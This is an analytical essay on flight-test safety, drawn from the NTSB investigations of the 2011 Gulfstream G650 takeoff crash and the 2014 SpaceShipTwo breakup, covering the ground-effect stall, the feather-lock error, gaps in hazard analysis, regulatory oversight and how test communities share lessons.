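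Federal rules set the minimum V2 at 1.13 times the reference stall speed, which is roughly the lowest speed at which the wings can support the aircraft. Gulfstream adopted that minimum. Its engineers then worked backwards from V2 to the speeds for liftoff and rotation, when the pilot raises the nose, using the gaps between these speeds on an earlier jet.

The method came from the Gulfstream IV of the 1980s. That aircraft's natural speed at 35 feet was slightly below the legal minimum, so the minimum was easy to meet. The FAA changed the formula in 2002. Nobody had checked the G650's natural speed against the new minimum, and the speed turned out to be well above it. The target for the accident flight's conditions was 135 knots. After the crash, Gulfstream simulated the whole takeoff and raised the target to 150. A wing produces about 23% more lift at 150 knots than at 135, so it can carry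 the aircraft at a smaller angle to the air.

In tests, the G650 repeatedly passed 35 feet faster than its target speed, V2. A pilot can reduce that speed by raising the nose sooner, which turns speed into height but brings the wing closer to a stall. Senior managers heard about the problem on 11 February 2011, and the company treated it as a matter of piloting technique. Two days later, a crew in Alabama tried pulling the control column back abruptly with 70 to 75 pounds of force; the rules allow at most 75. Their best result was still 3 knots too fast. During the session, the engineer leading the takeoff tests said that pulling harder would only make things worse. The pilot agreed, then added, "unless you make your V2 faster". He was right, but nobody formally considered raising V2.

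### Why a wing stalls earlier near the runway

A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too steep for the air to follow its upper surface. Within about one wingspan of the ground, or 100 feet for the G650, the runway alters the airflow around the wing. In this ground effect, the wing produces more lift at any given angle of attack but stalls at a smaller angle.

In the talk *Crash During Test Flight*, NTSB board member Weener (2013) attributes the early stall to the pressure along the top of the wing. Air speeds up over the front of the wing, where the pressure is low, then flows towards higher pressure at the back. This rise in pressure is steeper near the ground, so the slow air next to the wing loses momentum sooner and separates from it.

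Gulfstream knew about ground effect but underestimated it. Its engineers first assumed that the stall angle fell by 2 degrees near the ground, a figure based on wind tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011 the test leader cut this estimate to 1.6 degrees, apparently because he assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same near the ground as in free air. The technical literature was contradictory on that point. A computer analysis after the crash showed a reduction of up to 3.25 degrees.

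| For the accident flight | Degrees |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall angle away from the ground | 14.7 |
| Gulfstream's estimate of the stall angle near the ground | 13.1 |
| Angle at which the stall warning would operate | 12.3 |
| Angle at which the right wing stalled | 11.2 |

The warning was a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. Engineers had raised its threshold from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees in March because it kept going off and spoiling tests. The change removed nearly half the margin they thought they had, but even the old setting would have given no warning before a stall at 11.2 degrees.

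### Two rolls and two explanations

The first roll happened at Roswell on 16 November 2010, during a test to find the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground. The pilot, who would later command the accident flight, was doing the manoeuvre in a G650 for the first time. He raised the nose 3 degrees past his target, and just after liftoff the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they climbed away. The team immediately repeated the test without trouble.

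The team concluded that the pilot had over-rotated, raising the nose too far, and changed the hazard worksheet to require recent practice or a build-up. Later that month the pilot showed colleagues data in which the angle of attack peaked at 11.5 degrees. The aircraft had dropped a wing even though Gulfstream's estimate of the stall angle for that test was 12.2 degrees. Over-rotation didn't explain this, but nobody at the briefing asked whether the wing had stalled early.

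The second roll happened on 14 March 2011, during a takeoff with the right engine at idle. The pilot flying was later the co-pilot on the accident flight. The nose reached 12 degrees instead of 9, and about a second later the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right. As before, the other pilot pushed the nose down in time.

At first both pilots thought the aircraft had stalled, and the test leader worried that it had. He and the senior pilot from the flight then discussed the data. The angle of attack had again been about 11.5 degrees, and they didn't expect a stall below 13, so they ruled one out. They blamed a sideways slip instead, which they thought was worse because the yaw damper, a system that steadies the nose from side to side, was off.

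This reasoning was circular. They used the estimated stall angle to dismiss the best evidence that the estimate was wrong.

After the crash, Gulfstream and the NTSB did the analysis that could have been done in November. They used an engineering simulator to calculate the forces expected on an unstalled G650 and compared them with the forces needed to produce the recorded motion. A large unexplained rolling force would indicate that one wing had stalled. They found stall angles of 11.6 degrees in the November flight and 11 degrees in the March flight. From these flights, the NTSB estimated that ground effect could lower the stall angle by about 3.5 degrees, more than twice the figure Gulfstream was using on the day of the crash.

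Gulfstream had investigated similar events before. When a Gulfstream IV rolled during a takeoff test, the company's engineers established that it had stalled in ground effect, and they wrote two reports on a roll by a Gulfstream V. The chief test pilot suggested that those events might have received more attention because the FAA was taking part in the flights. That is plausible, but the Gulfstream IV's wingtip also hit the runway and the Gulfstream V landed hard, which would have been difficult to ignore even without the FAA.

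### Would a rule to stop have helped?

The NTSB contrasted Gulfstream's response with the Air Force's rule of putting affected test points on hold, and with the instruction in a Navy test pilot school manual to stop until testers have analysed and explained an unexpected result. Gulfstream had no adequate process to ensure that senior engineers reviewed such an event before testing continued. Weener argued that testing should have stopped after the rolls.

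A rule that applied only to unexplained events might not have changed much, though, because the team quickly found an explanation each time. After the March roll, the senior pilot suggested stopping takeoff tests until the yaw damper was working. The test leader agreed, and the team didn't fly another takeoff with an engine at idle until the day of the crash, 19 days later. But the team could restart the tests once someone had fixed the suspected cause, without having to show that it was the real cause.

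An effective hold would have required someone outside the team to test the explanation against the data. An aerodynamicist asked to show that a sideslip alone could produce the March roll would have had a good chance of finding the stall. Another clue was that the right wing had dropped just after liftoff at about 11.5 degrees in both events.

### Roswell, 2 April 2011

The crew began the first of 12 takeoffs at 7:17 a.m. The captain disliked the abrupt pull from the Alabama tests and used a smoother one. To keep the speed down, he spent less and less time at the target pitch of 9 degrees before raising the nose further. (Pitch is the angle of the nose above the horizon, and on the runway it is about the same as the angle of attack.)

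| Takeoffs | Flaps and engines | Target speed at 35 feet (knots) | Speed reached (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20 degrees, both engines | 147–148 | 152–156 |
| 5–7 | 20 degrees, one at idle | 135–136 | 139–142 |
| 8–10 | 10 degrees, both engines | 146–148 | 153–159 |
| 11 | 10 degrees, one at idle | 136 | 145 |
| 12 | 10 degrees, one at idle | 135 | Crashed |

The day before, the test leader had told the team to discontinue a takeoff if pitch reached 11 degrees during the initial part of the takeoff. He didn't specify when that part ended, which mattered because the pilot had to exceed 11 degrees at some point to climb. The limit wasn't on the test cards, and the crew mentioned it once, before the first takeoff.

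On the tenth takeoff, pitch reached 11 degrees half a second after liftoff. An engineer on the ground radioed that this was a little high. The captain explained that he was trying to capture the speed, and the team carried on. On the eleventh takeoff, the aircraft left the ground at 135 knots, only one knot below its target speed at 35 feet. Gulfstream's chief flight test engineer later called this a "fairly obvious" sign that the target was too low. Nobody noticed at the time, and the captain proposed a shorter pause.

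On the twelfth takeoff he didn't pause at all:

| Time from liftoff of the right wheels | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds before | The captain begins to raise the nose at about 127 knots |
| 0.1 seconds after | Pitch and angle of attack pass 11 degrees |
| 0.2 seconds after | The right wing stalls |
| 1.9 seconds after | The stick shaker operates for the first time |
| 2.3 seconds after | The right wingtip hits the runway |

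The captain pushed the nose down and the stick shaker stopped, which wrongly suggested that the wing was no longer stalled. The NTSB considered the crew's response understandable and thought that by the time the shaker restarted, no control input would likely have saved the aircraft.

The aircraft reached the 11-degree limit only about a tenth of a second before it stalled. Nobody in the cockpit or on the ground could have called a stop in that time, so the only realistic opportunities to stop were between takeoffs.

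The aircraft slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. Everyone aboard survived the impact, and three got out of their seats, but smoke and fire filled the cabin. Firefighters arrived three to four minutes later. Gulfstream hadn't told the airport that some of the tests were high risk, and hadn't accepted the fire station's offer of a standby crew. The NTSB recognised that a faster response might not have saved anyone.

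### Who could have stopped the takeoffs

Five people followed the tests from a telemetry trailer near a closed runway. One was a flight test engineer who relayed messages, three were aircraft performance engineers, and one looked after the data link. The head of the performance group compared the speed at 35 feet with the target. Nobody in the trailer had the job of comparing pitch or angle of attack with a limit, or of stopping the tests if the aircraft exceeded one.

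The head of the group thought the test leader was watching pitch. The test leader was aboard the aircraft, running the test while also monitoring the flight control system, because the second engineer aboard had never taken part in these takeoff tests. The engineer who radioed about high pitch after two takeoffs was subordinate to him. He was best placed to stop the tests, but he was also responsible for solving the speed problem and had too much else to do.

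The pilots could abandon any takeoff, but they relied on the stick shaker and a matching mark on their displays to warn them of an approaching stall. They didn't know that both were set too high.

### A review board without a safety officer

Gulfstream's safety review board considered the takeoff tests on 7 October 2010. About 30 people attended, including all four who later died, and the test leader presented the plan and the hazards. According to Weener, the board had to approve developmental tests before they began. That gave it a power that safety boards at Edwards lack. But its two chairs were the director of flight test and the vice president of flight operations, whose departments were responsible for the flying. The process also didn't specify when the board had to meet again, so in practice its control ended once it had approved the plan.

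Gulfstream rated takeoffs with one engine at idle as high risk. Its worksheet listed leaving the runway and hitting the ground as hazards, and gave them a low probability. It didn't list a stall or an uncommanded roll close to the ground, although both earlier jets had rolled in similar tests. The high rating was right, but it did little to protect the crew without a control for the hazard that killed them.

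Gulfstream also shared information about the tests poorly. The director of flight test learned of the March roll only a few days before the crash, and the vice president in charge of the G650 hadn't heard of either roll. The board's other chair didn't know that engineers had changed the stall estimate and the stick shaker setting. Gulfstream had a formal system for reporting design problems, but none for reporting safety events during test flights.

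No safety officer was responsible for receiving such reports. Gulfstream had a chief safety officer from 2000 to 2002, then abolished the position because, according to a senior vice president, the officer didn't have enough work. By 2011 the company had neither a company-wide safety manager nor a flight test safety officer. A safety officer might not have spotted the aerodynamic error, but one who received both reports could have compared them.

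Flight test also lacked a safety management system, a formal arrangement for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls still work. Gulfstream had been developing one for its other flight operations for about five years. The vice president of flight operations said the company hadn't extended it to flight test because nobody had published suitable guidance. The NTSB agreed that better guidance would help, but pointed out that manufacturers could have adapted existing guidance.

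### The schedule

Gulfstream had publicly committed to getting the G650 certified by the third quarter of 2011. If certification came after 28 September, the aircraft would have to meet safety requirements that had come into force since the company applied. One engineer told senior managers that the schedule left no room for anything to go wrong, and they said they accepted that risk.

The FAA's Atlanta office asked Gulfstream in July 2010 to adjust the schedule if necessary. On 31 March 2011, two days before the crash, the office wrote again about the "overly aggressive schedule" and refused a request to split one set of tests. The director of flight sciences expected delays, but said managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier".

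The pressure probably affected the analysis as well as the flying. Data from the November tests could have shown that the takeoff speeds were wrong, but the test leader finished his draft report on them only about a week before the crash, and the performance group didn't review it until a month after the crash. He had been planning the tests, running them and analysing the results. A company manual assigned the analysis to other engineers, but it hadn't been updated since 1998 and many employees didn't know its contents.

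Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure contributed to the accident, yet conceded that its "ambitious" schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. It is hard to see how both can be true. The NTSB said only that pressure "likely" played a part in particular mistakes, but AVweb's *NTSB* quotes its chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying that the two close calls "should have prompted a yellow flag". The G650 received its certificate on 7 September 2012, nearly a year late.

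### Reforms and recommendations

Gulfstream accepted "full responsibility" for the accident. Thurber (2012), in *Gulfstream's Party Submission on G650 Crash Published*, lists the company's early changes, including more frequent safety review boards, more support from design engineers and better emergency equipment. It also added an aviation safety officer, who reports directly to the company's president, and safety managers in flight test, flight operations and engineering.

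The revised worksheet for engine-out takeoffs listed a low-altitude stall as a hazard and required firefighters to be in position. Engineers at the test site began comparing takeoffs with a simulation as they happened, and Gulfstream promised to stop testing if the aircraft behaved abnormally and nobody could explain why. The new stall warning accounts for height above the ground. Gulfstream also increased takeoff thrust by 5% to keep the guaranteed 6,000-foot takeoff distance at the higher speeds. Nobody could have found this remedy by adjusting how hard the pilot pulled on the controls.

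Reporting to the president lets the safety officer bypass managers who would be held responsible for a delay. But the president also needs the aircraft to sell, so the officer isn't fully independent. The NTSB describes the job as making sure that safety processes exist and that people follow them, and doesn't mention a power to halt a test.

Tom Huff, a retired Navy test pilot, joined Gulfstream in 2012 to help set up the safety management system and provide independent oversight. In a later talk, *Safety Management In A Fly by wire world*, he said the hardest part was knowing whether an organisation was safe, because a lack of accidents doesn't prove it. He also said he thought telemetry should count as a way of monitoring whether crews fly safely, but a professional auditor from outside flight testing disagreed. It is easier to trust that outside auditors are independent, but they may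 not understand the work well enough to judge it.

The NTSB made ten recommendations. It asked Gulfstream to commission an independent audit of flight test safety before its next major programme and to share what it had learned. It asked the FAA to warn manufacturers about stalls in ground effect and to tell airports to coordinate high-risk tests with test teams. It also asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee to write guidance on test procedures and safety programmes for manufacturers. The committee replied that safety management systems were relatively new to flight testing. The NTSB did not recommend that the FAA make rules for manufacturers' own tests.

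### What the law requires

A manufacturer first runs developmental tests to learn how its aircraft behaves, then repeats selected tests under FAA supervision to earn a certificate. The Roswell crash happened during developmental testing, when the FAA had no formal oversight authority. FAA staff attended Gulfstream's safety review board, but the company didn't need their agreement for developmental flights.

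The law is stricter about certification tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company had to stop testing if its test pilot was unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if the aircraft failed to meet requirements in a way that made further tests unduly hazardous. It could resume only after showing it had taken corrective action. Training material from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses, contains the same wording, so the rule doesn't seem to have changed. The rule in effect gives the pilot a veto, but that would have done little at Roswell, because the pilots didn't know what they were risking.

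The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021) also concentrates on certification. Its "Avoid" category, which the Air Force's matrix lacks, is for tests that nobody may fly unless the risk can be reduced. The FAA can halt certification tests it considers unsafe, but it only encourages manufacturers to develop a risk process that the FAA accepts and to report unexpected events.

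The main change since the crash came in 2024, after Congress ordered the FAA to act. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires companies that hold both the design and production certificates for an aircraft to have a safety management system. Eick's *Part 5 Overview* (2024) explains that companies that make only parts can still choose whether to take part. A start-up flying its first prototype has neither certificate, so the requirement may not apply to it until late in its testing.

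The FAA limits the rule to activities that directly affect aviation safety, which should include an established manufacturer's test flights. Such a company must now by law look for hazards and check its risk controls, and it would struggle to justify leaving flight test out, as Gulfstream did. The rule still lets the company design much of the system itself. As of 2026, federal law doesn't seem to require an independent safety review board for developmental flights, or to make a manufacturer stop flying after an unexplained roll.

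## The SpaceShipTwo breakup of 2014

SpaceShipTwo, a spaceplane that Virgin Galactic planned to use to carry six paying passengers at a time to the edge of space, broke up over the Mojave Desert on 31 October 2014, during its fourth powered flight. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was badly hurt. Scaled Composites, which built and tested SpaceShipTwo, had to submit a hazard analysis to the FAA to get an experimental permit for its rocket-powered flights, whereas Gulfstream didn't need the FAA to accept its hazard analysis before a developmental flight.

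Alsbury had moved one lever about 14 seconds too early. Scaled hadn't considered in its hazard analysis that a pilot might do this. The FAA had noticed in 2013 that the analysis left out human error, and had waived the requirement to include it.

### Why one lever was enough

A carrier aircraft released SpaceShipTwo at about 46,000 feet, and a rocket motor drove it into a steep climb. For the return, the crew would swing the craft's twin tail booms upwards by about 60 degrees. Burt Rutan, Scaled's founder, devised this "feather" so the craft would fall like a shuttlecock, belly first and with little steering.

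The co-pilot worked the feather with two levers. One released the locks that held the booms down, and the other made pneumatic actuators raise them. Virgin Galactic (2015) explained in a submission to the NTSB why using the first lever alone could destroy the craft. In the transonic range, roughly Mach 0.8 to 1.2, air flows faster than sound over some parts of a vehicle and slower over others. During a powered climb at those speeds, the tail produced more upward force than the actuators could resist without the locks. By Mach 1.4 the air pushed the tail down, so the feather would stay in place even when unlocked.

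It might seem safer to leave the locks alone until the motor had stopped. Pilots did that on SpaceShipOne, the smaller predecessor, according to Flying magazine. But Scaled's engineers feared that SpaceShipTwo might not survive a return from above Mach 1.8 with its tail stuck down. They wanted the crew to find out before that speed whether the locks would open, while it was still possible to shut down the motor and glide home. The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight* gives the speeds they chose:

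| Speed | What it meant for the crew |
|---|---|
| Mach 1.2 | The lowest speed at which engineers thought unlocking was safe |
| Mach 1.4 | The co-pilot unlocks the feather |
| Mach 1.5 | A warning appears if the feather is still locked |
| Mach 1.8 | The crew shuts down the motor and aborts if the feather is still locked |

The precaution against one catastrophe had therefore made another possible. The step was also nearly new. On the two previous powered flights, the crew had unlocked the feather at about the time the motor burned out, and on the first powered flight they hadn't used the feather at all.

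### Thirteen seconds

The plan for 31 October was to burn the motor for 38 seconds, twice as long as before, and reach Mach 2 and 135,000 feet. The motor used a new nylon-based fuel. Alsbury had memorised three tasks for the climb: call out Mach 0.8, read out the position of the horizontal stabilisers as Siebold adjusted them, and unlock the feather at Mach 1.4. Scaled Composites thought events would move too fast for the pilots to use a written checklist, or for one pilot to call for an action and the other to confirm it.

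The times below come mainly from Virgin Galactic's submission. The planned unlocking time is an estimate based on simulator tests the NTSB ran after the accident.

| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Siebold tells Alsbury to fire the motor |
| 7.6 | SpaceShipTwo passes Mach 0.8, and Alsbury calls it out |
| 9.1 | Alsbury says "unlocking" |
| 9.6 | The lever reaches the unlocked position |
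| About 12 | Both pilots remark that the nose is pitching up |
| 13.5 | Telemetry stops as the craft breaks up |
| About 23 | Planned time for unlocking, at Mach 1.4 |

Flight Safety Foundation, working from the NTSB's final report, gives the speed at unlocking as Mach 0.82, while Virgin Galactic gives it as Mach 0.92. Both speeds are transonic and far too low for unlocking.

Nobody was in a position to correct the mistake. Siebold was concentrating on his pitch guidance and didn't see Alsbury reach for the lever. The control room received video of the cockpit, but telemetry stopped 3.9 seconds after Alsbury unlocked the feather. In the earlier example of a diving aircraft, the pilot responded five seconds after an engineer's warning.

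Scaled had time for more analysis before the flight, and had shown that it was willing to delay flying to do it. Matt Stinemetze, the programme manager, postponed the flight from 23 October because engineers needed to study new data on structural loads. He felt pressure from Virgin Galactic to fly, but his own managers backed him. George Whitesides, Virgin Galactic's chief executive, then asked, "What else are we missing?"

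The two companies held a four-hour meeting to answer him. Cory Bird, a Scaled vice president, recalled that they discussed the feather locks "quite a bit", but nobody raised the possibility of unlocking them too soon. Stinemetze had just used his authority to stop the flight, but that authority couldn't help with a hazard nobody had named.

### What the fault trees left out

Scaled used fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If engineers can estimate how often each failure happens, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top. For one such event, the feather moving without a command during the climb, Scaled calculated a probability that met a target of one in a million flights, and concluded that no further precautions were needed.

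The calculation covered mechanical causes, and it included human error only where a pilot responded wrongly to some other failure. It left out the possibility that a pilot would do a routine task at the wrong moment while everything was working.

As an invented example, suppose mechanical faults would release the feather once in a million flights, and a trained co-pilot would unlock it early once in 10,000. Either event would destroy the craft, so the combined probability is about 101 in a million. That is about 100 times the target, and better locks would barely reduce it. To stay near the target, Scaled would have had to assume that a co-pilot would make this mistake less than once in a million flights, and I doubt anyone would have signed that claim if it had been written down.

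Terry Hardy, a former FAA employee who consulted for its space office, objected to the method more generally. He told the NTSB that a probability could be useful for a vehicle with little or no flight experience, but that nobody should rely on it alone. He said Scaled ended its analysis if the probability was low enough, and could then skip documenting its precautions.

The assumption about pilots may have come from airliner certification. A post on a system safety mailing list, *UC The Accident to SpaceShip2*, quotes guidance that lets analysts assume crews will perform a task correctly if someone has evaluated the task and found it reasonable. But the FAA's guidance for experimental rockets specifically told companies to consider that a crew member might operate a control at the wrong time. Scaled had consulted that guidance and told investigators it believed its analysis fully covered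 such errors.

Scaled's engineers knew that an unlocked feather in the transonic range would be catastrophic, and pilots described the rule against it as common knowledge. But Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* reports that the only documented discussions of the loads on the tail were an email and a PowerPoint presentation from more than three years earlier. Neither the pilots' handbook nor the test card included a warning about unlocking the feather early, and pilots who did so in the simulator saw nothing happen.

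### One more line in the worksheet

On an Air Force-style worksheet, the missing entry would be a single cause: "the co-pilot unlocks the feather before Mach 1.4". The team would then have to write something in the next column. Its options, in the usual order of preference, might have been these:

| Type of precaution | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Fit a device that blocks the lever at transonic speeds |
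| Test method | Fly a shorter burn first, so that the crew can unlock after the motor stops |
| Warning | Add a light that shows when unlocking is safe |
| Procedure | Have the pilot confirm the speed before the co-pilot touches the lever |
| Training | Make the simulator break up when someone unlocks early |

Scaled relied on training, the last of these, but didn't clearly tell the trainees what the training was meant to prevent. After the accident, Virgin Galactic fitted a mechanical inhibit, put an explicit warning in the handbook and checklist, and required one pilot to confirm the other's safety-critical actions. *SpaceShipTwo Accident* (See, 2016), a presentation to nuclear weapons safety specialists, points out that the published fixes didn't mention an indicator light.

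The inhibit needs its own worksheet line because it could jam and keep the feather locked, which is the danger that early unlocking was supposed to reveal. But the crew would discover a jam at Mach 1.4 and still have until Mach 1.8 to abort. The inhibit therefore replaces an error that gave the crew four seconds with a fault they had already planned for.

Flying magazine defended Scaled, arguing that pilots can destroy most aircraft in many ways and engineers can't fit a lock against every one. The NTSB blamed Alsbury's mistake on time pressure, vibration and acceleration. Flying called this explanation circular because the main evidence that he was overwhelmed was the mistake itself. The cockpit video showed little vibration, and both pilots had rehearsed the flight more than 100 times.

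Flying is probably right that nobody knows why Alsbury unlocked early, but the NTSB's case against the design doesn't depend on the reason. Alsbury had only three tasks during the climb, and a reviewer could have asked of each one what would happen if he did it early, late or not at all. One of those nine questions would have exposed the problem. Unlocking early is also a more likely slip than, for example, lowering the landing gear under power, because he had to pull the unlocking lever on this flight anyway and had a deadline for doing it.

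The NTSB staff's draft named Alsbury's action as the probable cause and Scaled's omission as a contributing cause, according to *Scaled's Failure To Protect Against Human Error Led to Loss of SpaceShipTwo*. Christopher Hart, the chairman, proposed reversing the order, and the board adopted a version that put Scaled's failure first. Robert Sumwalt, another member, asked the staff whether a single mechanical failure with the same result would have been acceptable, and they said it would not.

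### A permit and an unrequested waiver

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation issues experimental permits that last a year. To get one, an applicant must submit a hazard analysis showing how it has identified each hazard, reduced it, and verified that the precautions work. Scaled needed a permit for its rocket-powered flights, so the office could block them, and the office's staff didn't work for Scaled.

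The office gave Scaled its first permit on 23 May 2012 without noticing the gap in the analysis. Scaled had designed and built the vehicle before consultations began, which would have made design changes expensive. When Scaled applied for a renewal in March 2013, the office found that the company had not listed human or software errors as causes of hazards. Hardy had been raising similar concerns, and officials eventually agreed with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pieces of falling spaceship barely missed people, new evidence shows* (2015).

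The office could have sent the analysis back, but its head, George Nield, signed a waiver on 9 July 2013, and the FAA granted another in 2014. Scaled hadn't asked for a waiver and told investigators it was surprised to get one. An employee of the office said the FAA's lawyers treated a deficient application as an implied request for a waiver, a view that staff there didn't share.

The notice in the Federal Register (2013) sets out the reasoning. Scaled had left out these errors on the grounds that its existing precautions would prevent them. This assumes the result of the analysis in order to avoid doing it, because nobody can judge a precaution without knowing which error it is supposed to stop. The FAA nevertheless relied on those precautions to conclude that the flights wouldn't endanger the public. Several of them failed on the day:

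| Precaution in the waiver | 31 October 2014 |
|---|---|
| Training in a realistic simulator | The simulator didn't reproduce the vibration and loads, or the effect of unlocking early |
| Two pilots, who can correct each other's errors | Siebold didn't see the lever move |
| Changing one parameter at a time | The crew had a new fuel, a burn twice as long and a new point for unlocking |
| A remote area and a craft that pilots can steer away from people | The craft broke up, and pieces landed near a high school in Ridgecrest, about 30 miles away |

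The office needed to ask which single errors could destroy the craft and which precaution would catch each of them. That didn't require predicting the accident, though such a table is easy to draw up in hindsight. According to *FAA Will Respond to NTSB's SpaceShipTwo Report Within 90 Days*, the NTSB found that the FAA granted the waivers without understanding whether the precautions would protect against such an error. See adds that the FAA never checked whether Scaled was carrying out the precautions.

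### Deadlines and deleted questions

Federal law gives the office 120 days to decide on a permit. The office can pause that period if it needs more information, but SpaceNews reports that it never did so for Scaled. Managers were proud of never missing a deadline. One evaluator described "a lot of pressure, political pressure" to issue permits even when the staff were uncomfortable with an application. The NTSB didn't identify the source of this pressure, and industry officials said they had seen no sign of outside pressure.

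The staff also couldn't question Scaled freely. They sent their questions to managers, who deleted those they considered irrelevant to public safety. One official then handled most of the communication with the company. One person complained that the answers were so "washed out" that they no longer matched the original questions. The FAA said it filtered questions to avoid burdening companies.

The filtering reflected a legal distinction between the public and those on board. The office must protect people on the ground and their property, while those on board must accept the risks in writing. The FAA can regulate the crew mainly because a crew in control keeps the vehicle away from everyone else. A manager could therefore delete a question about the feather on the grounds that it concerned only the pilots.

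The distinction between protecting the public and protecting the crew made little sense for this hazard. The breakup that killed Alsbury also scattered wreckage over 33 miles, and the Los Angeles Times reported that pieces barely missed people. The rule that the FAA waived was itself a public safety rule, so the reviewers were entitled to ask about human error even though they had no authority to protect the crew.

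The office was independent of Scaled, but it had a stake in the industry because Congress had told it to encourage commercial launches as well as regulate them. In the waiver, the office cited economic growth and space tourism as reasons why granting it was in the public interest. Nobody in the office stood to make money from SpaceShipTwo, but refusing the waiver would have meant holding up a company that the office was supposed to help.

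Flying doubted that stricter paperwork would have made anyone think of an early unlocking. It may be right, especially since Scaled believed it had already complied. But returning the analysis would have forced Scaled's engineers to write about pilots' mistakes. They knew exactly what an unlocked feather would do at Mach 0.9, so I think they would probably have found this mistake.

### What Scaled and the FAA did afterwards

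Scaled maintained that safety had always been critical to its culture and that its pilots were experienced and well trained. It said it had made changes, including adding expertise in human factors, the study of how people perform and make mistakes. Previously, nobody on its staff had specialised in the subject. Virgin Galactic took over the test programme.

The NTSB can't require changes. It addressed eight of its ten recommendations to the FAA and none to either company. Among other things, it recommended that the FAA make applicants identify every crew task that could be catastrophic if done wrongly or at the wrong time, let technical staff talk directly to applicants, and define more clearly which questions concern public safety. The FAA promised a reply within 90 days. It had already begun setting up a safety management system for its space office, which the NTSB welcomed.

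### The law in 2026

Congress still bars the FAA from making general rules for the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. It imposed this "learning period" in 2004, initially for eight years, so that regulation wouldn't stifle a new industry. After several extensions, the period now ends on 1 January 2028, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

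The main exception is that the FAA can restrict a design feature or operating practice once it has caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The agency could apparently have banned feather locks without an inhibit after Alsbury's death, but not before the first accident or close call.

Experts and industry disagree about whether Congress should let the moratorium end. The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, and an independent assessment by the RAND Corporation agreed that the moratorium should expire. In April 2025, an industry committee convened by the FAA found no urgent need for a new framework because the business was still at an early stage. The FAA has estimated that final rules could take effect around April 2028 if Congress doesn't extend the moratorium again. In the meantime, according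 to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, the agency proposed new rules in November 2026 on aborting rocket flights and on the risks of re-entry, ahead of a wider licensing overhaul in 2027.

Rules that protect people on board would remove a manager's best reason for deleting a question about the crew, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the FAA from waiving a requirement that an applicant had failed to meet.

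## How flight testers share lessons, and whether review reduces accidents

Gulfstream's 2010 worksheet for engine-out takeoffs omitted the hazard of a stall just after liftoff, although two other manufacturers had already encountered it. In August 1999, an Embraer ERJ-135 taking off in Washington state rolled left with its nose almost high enough to stall, and dragged a wingtip. In October 2000, a Bombardier Challenger 604 pitched up steeply on takeoff from Wichita, rolled and crashed, killing all three people aboard. Both cases appear in the Flight Test Safety Committee's 80-page list, *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents*. The details differed from Gulfstream's (the Challenger's fuel could shift backwards in its tanks), but either case was reason enough to add the hazard to the worksheet.

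### How a lesson travels

Flight testers share such lessons mostly through the Society of Experimental Test Pilots and the Society of Flight Test Engineers, whose members work for competing companies, the armed services, NASA and the FAA. No central authority passes lessons from one manufacturer to the next. The pilots' society approved a separate Flight Test Safety Committee in 1994 because some members thought its annual symposium didn't focus enough on safety. The committee held its first workshop in 1996.

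Rod Huete, a former chief of safety at Edwards, described this history at a later Flight Test Safety Committee workshop. He had helped make the F-16 training film about an engineer who keeps quiet, and he presented a paper on the same kind of training at the 1993 symposium. In January 1995 the X-31 control room team, also at Edwards, made several of the mistakes the film warned about. Huete thinks the training could have prevented the X-31 crash. Nobody can know that, but the lesson was clearly available and hadn't changed how the team behaved. He now argues that slides on teamwork are useless and that teams should rehearse in a control room connected to a simulator.

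The workshops are fairly small. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter, *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* (2024), 165 people attended that year, and about a quarter of those who answered a survey belonged to neither society. The committee also publishes a podcast, videos of talks, and an archive of accident reports and articles dating back to 1929.

NASA and the FAA built a more direct tool, an online database where testers could look up other teams' hazard worksheets. NASA expected it to become a one-stop reference guide, but people stopped adding to it. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 23-11* (2023), a tester of electric aircraft describes searching the database for "battery" and finding only worksheets about stall chutes, whose release mechanisms need charged batteries. The database went offline around the end of 2024 because it couldn't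 meet NASA's cybersecurity requirements.

The committee brought it back in mid-2026 as SAFETY NET, with a language model that searches the old worksheets. Rogerson (2026), the committee's chairman, estimated in *FTSW Chair Update* that it found 90% to 95% of the relevant ones in trials. It shows the originals but does not write new worksheets, because a subtle error could be dangerous and because the committee wants testers to do that thinking themselves. (The Air Force Test Center's own assistant does write first drafts.) Rogerson acknowledged in *Safety Net THA Tool Is Online* that the tool launched with only the worksheets from the old database. He doubts that any of them cover electric aircraft, which many new companies are now developing.

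Air Force test teams at Edwards can also look for lessons in the closure reports that other teams wrote after similar tests. NASA keeps a searchable collection of lessons from across the agency and publishes casebooks such as the one by Merlin and colleagues. All of these depend on teams writing down what surprised them, which they do at the end of a project, when they are tired and their best people may already have moved to the next one.

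### Why testers share, and what they hold back

Much of the motive for sharing lessons is personal. Rogerson tells newcomers that the connections they make at a workshop will last the rest of their careers. An engineer who has met a competitor's engineers can ask them about a strange result without going through either company's lawyers.

Contributors also want protection. According to Wikipedia's *Flight Test Safety Committee*, one of the committee's stated aims is to keep shared data from reflecting on the past accidents of its members or their organisations. The committee forbids journalists to use workshop talks without the authors' written consent, and it plans to remove companies' names from new worksheets. But the industry is so small that an entry describing the wing, weight and flap setting may identify the aircraft even without the company's name. If those details are removed too,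 another team may not be able to tell whether the hazard applies to its own aircraft.

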